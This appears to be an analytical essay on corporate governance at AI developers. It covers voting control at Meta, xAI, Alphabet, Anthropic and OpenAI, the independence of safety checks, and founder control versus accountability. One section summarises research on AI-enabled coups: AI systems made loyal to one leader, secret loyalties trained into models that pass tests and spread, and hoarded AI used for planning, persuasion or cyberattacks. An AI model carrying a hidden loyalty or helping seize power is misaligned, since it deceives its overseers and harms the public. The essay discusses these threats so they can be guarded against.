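Companies often present their safeguards as layers, each meant to catch what the others miss. Suppose three checks each miss half of all bad decisions. If they fail independently, a bad decision will get past all three only one time in eight. But if one executive can suppress all three, they will tend to fail together, and may catch few more bad decisions than a single check would.

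Caputo (2024), in *What AI Labs Can Learn From Independent Agencies About Self-Regulation*, found that OpenAI's rules gave the chief executive some control over the board's information, because the chief executive appointed the Safety Advisory Group. The board relied on that group to learn about risks that the chief executive might be ignoring. If the staff who tested a model thought it was dangerous and the group disagreed, the group could recommend doing nothing. Caputo proposed that the board ratify the group's members, that they be protected from removal, and that their funding not depend on the company's growth.

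Sutskever's behaviour in 2023 also supports the second claim. He was a co-founder, a director and the chief scientist, yet he waited a year for the board's membership to change and hid his memo from the man it was about. A junior researcher has none of these advantages, and the same managers may control her promotion, her unvested shares, her access to the model and whether her test results reach the board.

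However, executives who use these controls may have to explain why a safety chair left, and researchers can resign or talk to reporters. Central control can also help executives create checks quickly. Anthropic's leaders gave METR's evaluators employee-like access within weeks of promising it, which might have taken much longer if several independent bodies had needed to agree. But when a check is created by one executive's decision, another such decision is usually enough to end it.

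Some controls are harder to take back because they come from outside the company. A chief executive who controlled every internal appointment at OpenAI would still have to meet Delaware's conditions. The second claim is therefore strongest for checks that exist entirely within a company.

### How few people hold the controls

The table shows who holds the deciding votes at five developers or their parent companies, and the smallest group that could win a contested top-level vote by acting together.

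| Company | Who holds the deciding votes | Smallest winning group |
|---|---|---|
| Meta | Mark Zuckerberg, with about 60% of the votes | One person |
| SpaceX, which owns xAI | Elon Musk, through shares with extra votes | Probably one person |
| Alphabet, which owns Google DeepMind | Larry Page and Sergey Brin, with a majority between them | Two people |
| Anthropic | Seven founders on general shareholder matters; the board on dismissing the chief executive | Four founders or four directors |
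| OpenAI | The Foundation's 11 directors | Six directors |

Mark Zuckerberg holds 60 percent of the votes at Meta, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic CEO Borrowing a Page From Mark Zuckerberg and Elon Musk's Playbook* (2026), so he can defeat a shareholder proposal that every other investor supports. Meta's directors could in theory dismiss him as chief executive, but he could then replace them.

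Meta's experience is some evidence that such control can be expensive. Activist shareholders spent years raising children's safety at its annual meetings, and the company resisted them. In August 2026 it agreed to pay up to $18 billion to resolve concerns over the issue, according to The Straits Times. A company whose leader needed other shareholders' votes would have had more reason to negotiate with the activists earlier, though the settlement does not prove that their proposals would have protected children.

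Musk's position at xAI is similar. SpaceX took over xAI in 2026, and SpaceX's stock market listing later that year concentrated power in him. Before the merger, SpaceX said in a filing with US regulators that he held almost 79 percent of the votes.

xAI also shows how quietly an owner can remove a safeguard. Musk founded it in Nevada as a benefit corporation, a form similar to Delaware's public benefit corporation. CNBC reported in 2025 that xAI had dropped this status by May 2024, without announcing it. Musk was at that time suing OpenAI for abandoning its mission.

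Google DeepMind has less independence than any other developer in the table because another company owns it. When its founders sold DeepMind to Google in 2014, they asked for an ethics board to oversee the technology, but Google never published a list of members. The founders then spent years negotiating for more autonomy. The Wall Street Journal reported in 2021 that they had wanted a legal structure like those nonprofits use, because they thought a single company should not control such powerful AI. Google ended the talks that year, and in 2023 it merged DeepMind with its other main AI laboratory.

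DeepMind's founders had little leverage when they sought autonomy from Google. The company lost £477 million in 2019, and Google waived a debt of about £1.1 billion. The founders could have resigned, but they would have left behind their computers and much of their research. Google also had a reasonable case for refusing, since it had paid for nearly everything and would have kept paying while giving up control. Autonomy might not have made DeepMind safer, because it could have left the founders answering to fewer people.

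Companies are normally run by a small group, but that group's power has limits. AI developers need chips, electricity, cloud computing and permission to operate, which other companies and governments control. Developers also compete for researchers, who can leave. The third claim is therefore accurate for controls inside the companies, but much less accurate for what they need from outside. An outside supplier can do a developer serious harm, but does so only when it suits its own interests. When OpenAI's board removed the chief executive in 2023, Microsoft had more influence over the outcome than most of the directors did, and it used that influence to support the chief executive.

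### When AI can do the work of people who refuse

*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar of the research organisation Forethought, argues that automation will weaken people's power to stop a coup by refusing to take part. Anyone who has tried to seize a country has needed soldiers, officials and workers to cooperate. AI systems that can do these jobs would remove that need.

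The paper describes three dangers. A leader could replace people with AI systems that are loyal to the leader rather than to the law or an institution. Somebody could train a secret loyalty into a system, which would then behave normally in tests and spread to many other organisations. Or a few people could keep the best AI for themselves and use it to plan, persuade or attack computer networks. The leaders of an AI developer would be well placed to do all three, because they would have the most capable systems first.

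The same reasoning applies to ordinary disputes over safety. Suppose AI does 80 percent of a developer's work and keeps running during a walkout, and that the employees who leave did a proportional share of the rest. A walkout by 95 percent of the staff, about the share that signed OpenAI's letter, would then reduce the company's output by 19 percent, compared with 95 percent if employees did all the work.

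Developers have moved some way in this direction. Stix and colleagues noted that AI generated more than a quarter of Google's new code in 2024. In March 2025, Dario Amodei predicted that AI would write 90 percent of code within three to six months and essentially all of it within a year. By late 2026, AI was writing most of the code at the leading developers. In July 2026, OpenAI had tens of thousands of agents working on one set of security experiments, many times the number of people it employed when its staff rebelled in 2023.

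Writing code is only part of AI research, so these figures do not show how much work would continue if the staff left. People still choose many of the experiments, judge ambiguous results and decide what to release. If each release needs one human expert's approval, that person could block it by refusing, even when AI does 99 percent of the work. Automation may therefore reduce the power of most employees while increasing the power of a few, at least until AI can do the jobs of those few too.

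Employees are also witnesses to what a developer does. Today, an executive who wants to hide a dangerous test result needs everyone who worked on the test to stay silent. If AI agents run the test and write the report, perhaps only two or three people will know the result. Losing these witnesses could matter more than employees' loss of bargaining power, because overseers, regulators and journalists all depend on people with firsthand knowledge.

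AI systems might take over some of the staff's role as a check by refusing harmful orders or reporting them. Davidson and colleagues want developers to train their models not to help anyone seize power, and to have independent experts check them for secret loyalties. The people who control training could remove this behavior, so the protection works only if no small group can retrain a model unobserved.

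Automation could also strengthen a board. OpenAI's directors gave way largely because they could not run the company without its staff. A board that could use AI to keep a company running after a mass resignation could more easily dismiss a popular chief executive. It would first need control of the systems, including the passwords, model weights and data centres. If the chief executive controls those, automation would strengthen the chief executive instead. The fourth claim is right that ordinary staff will probably lose influence, but the current executives will not necessarily gain it.

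### The case for founder control

Anthropic's founders have the most developed defence of concentrated power. Anthropic told investors that its founders are "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission". As examples of business it had limited for that mission, it cited its restrictions on access to Mythos Preview, a model with strong hacking skills, and its decision to spend computing power on research and safety instead of building image and video generators. Investors who controlled the votes might have objected to both decisions.

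According to The Next Web, the usual argument for shares with extra votes is that they let leaders plan for the long term without chasing each quarter's share price. AI safety makes this argument stronger than it is for most businesses. A developer that delays a dangerous model bears the whole cost of the delay, while the benefit goes mostly to people who own no shares. Ordinary investors have little financial reason to approve the delay, so a company may be able to act on its mission only if someone can overrule them.

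Defenders of founder control can also cite November 2023, when OpenAI's board removed the chief executive. Employees, the largest investor and several executives had separate sources of power, and most of them used it to restore him. This reversed the decision of the one body with a legal duty to put the mission first. Spreading power among people who all gain from faster growth does little to slow a company down. If the board had also controlled the technology and the computers, its decision might have lasted.

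This reading assumes that the directors were right to dismiss Altman. If they were wrong, the staff corrected a serious mistake by four people who had not checked their evidence, and OpenAI was lucky that power was dispersed. The public still cannot tell which account is more accurate, so the events of 2023 do not prove that dispersed power fails, as defenders of founder control might argue, or that overseers need more power, as their critics might.

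Altman's own testimony gives a reason not to rely on founders. He said OpenAI's founders did not think any one person should control advanced AI, "no matter how good their intents are". According to Altman, his co-founders once asked Musk what would happen to OpenAI if Musk controlled it and then died, and Musk replied that control might pass to his children. Musk and Altman are opponents, so the story may be unfair to Musk, but the question applies to every founder. Extra votes protect a founder's understanding of the mission, including any mistakes in it, and the founder may change or be replaced by someone with other aims.

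### Protection and escape

Concentrated power protects a company's mission when it shields the people who hold it from investors but leaves them answerable to someone for the mission. If they answer to no one, nobody can correct them. The same voting share can have either effect, so determining which one it has requires evidence about how the company behaves.

| Evidence | Suggests protection of the mission | Suggests escape from correction |
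|---|---|---|
| An overseer disagrees with the leaders | The overseer sometimes wins, at a real cost to the company | The leaders always win, or the overseer never disagrees |
| A reviewer reaches an unwelcome conclusion | The reviewer keeps the same access and publishes again | The company narrows the access or ends the work |
| The company changes its rules | Independent overseers approve, and some changes reduce the leaders' power | The leaders change the rules alone, mostly in their own favour |
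| A founder leaves or dies | Control passes to people the founder did not choose | Control passes to the founder's allies or family |

A company's willingness to accept commercial losses is limited evidence that its internal checks work. Anthropic lost some revenue by declining to build image generators and some time by delaying a training run in November 2026. These decisions suggest that its founders take the mission seriously. But the founders made them voluntarily, so the decisions do not show what would happen if somebody else thought the founders were wrong.

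METR's November finding that Anthropic had understated the acceleration of its AI development is informative about whether Anthropic accepts correction, because the finding came from outside the company and Anthropic did not suppress it. If METR keeps its access after several such findings, that will be good evidence that Anthropic does accept correction. However, the founders are expected to control the committee that can block the trust's choice for the seventh director. That is evidence against it, because it gives the people under review a say over who reviews them.

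OpenAI's record is similarly mixed. Delaware's conditions led the OpenAI Foundation to add Paul Christiano as a director, but the company has never published the full findings on Altman's dismissal. Meta and xAI have no comparable overseer, so outsiders must rely on lawsuits, regulators and resignations to learn whether those companies' leaders accept correction.

Anthropic's decision in January 2027 on whether to start the delayed training run may show whether anyone can correct the founders. Their response to a public objection from the trustees or METR would be the best evidence yet, but outsiders will learn little about who holds the power if the founders, the trustees and METR all agree.
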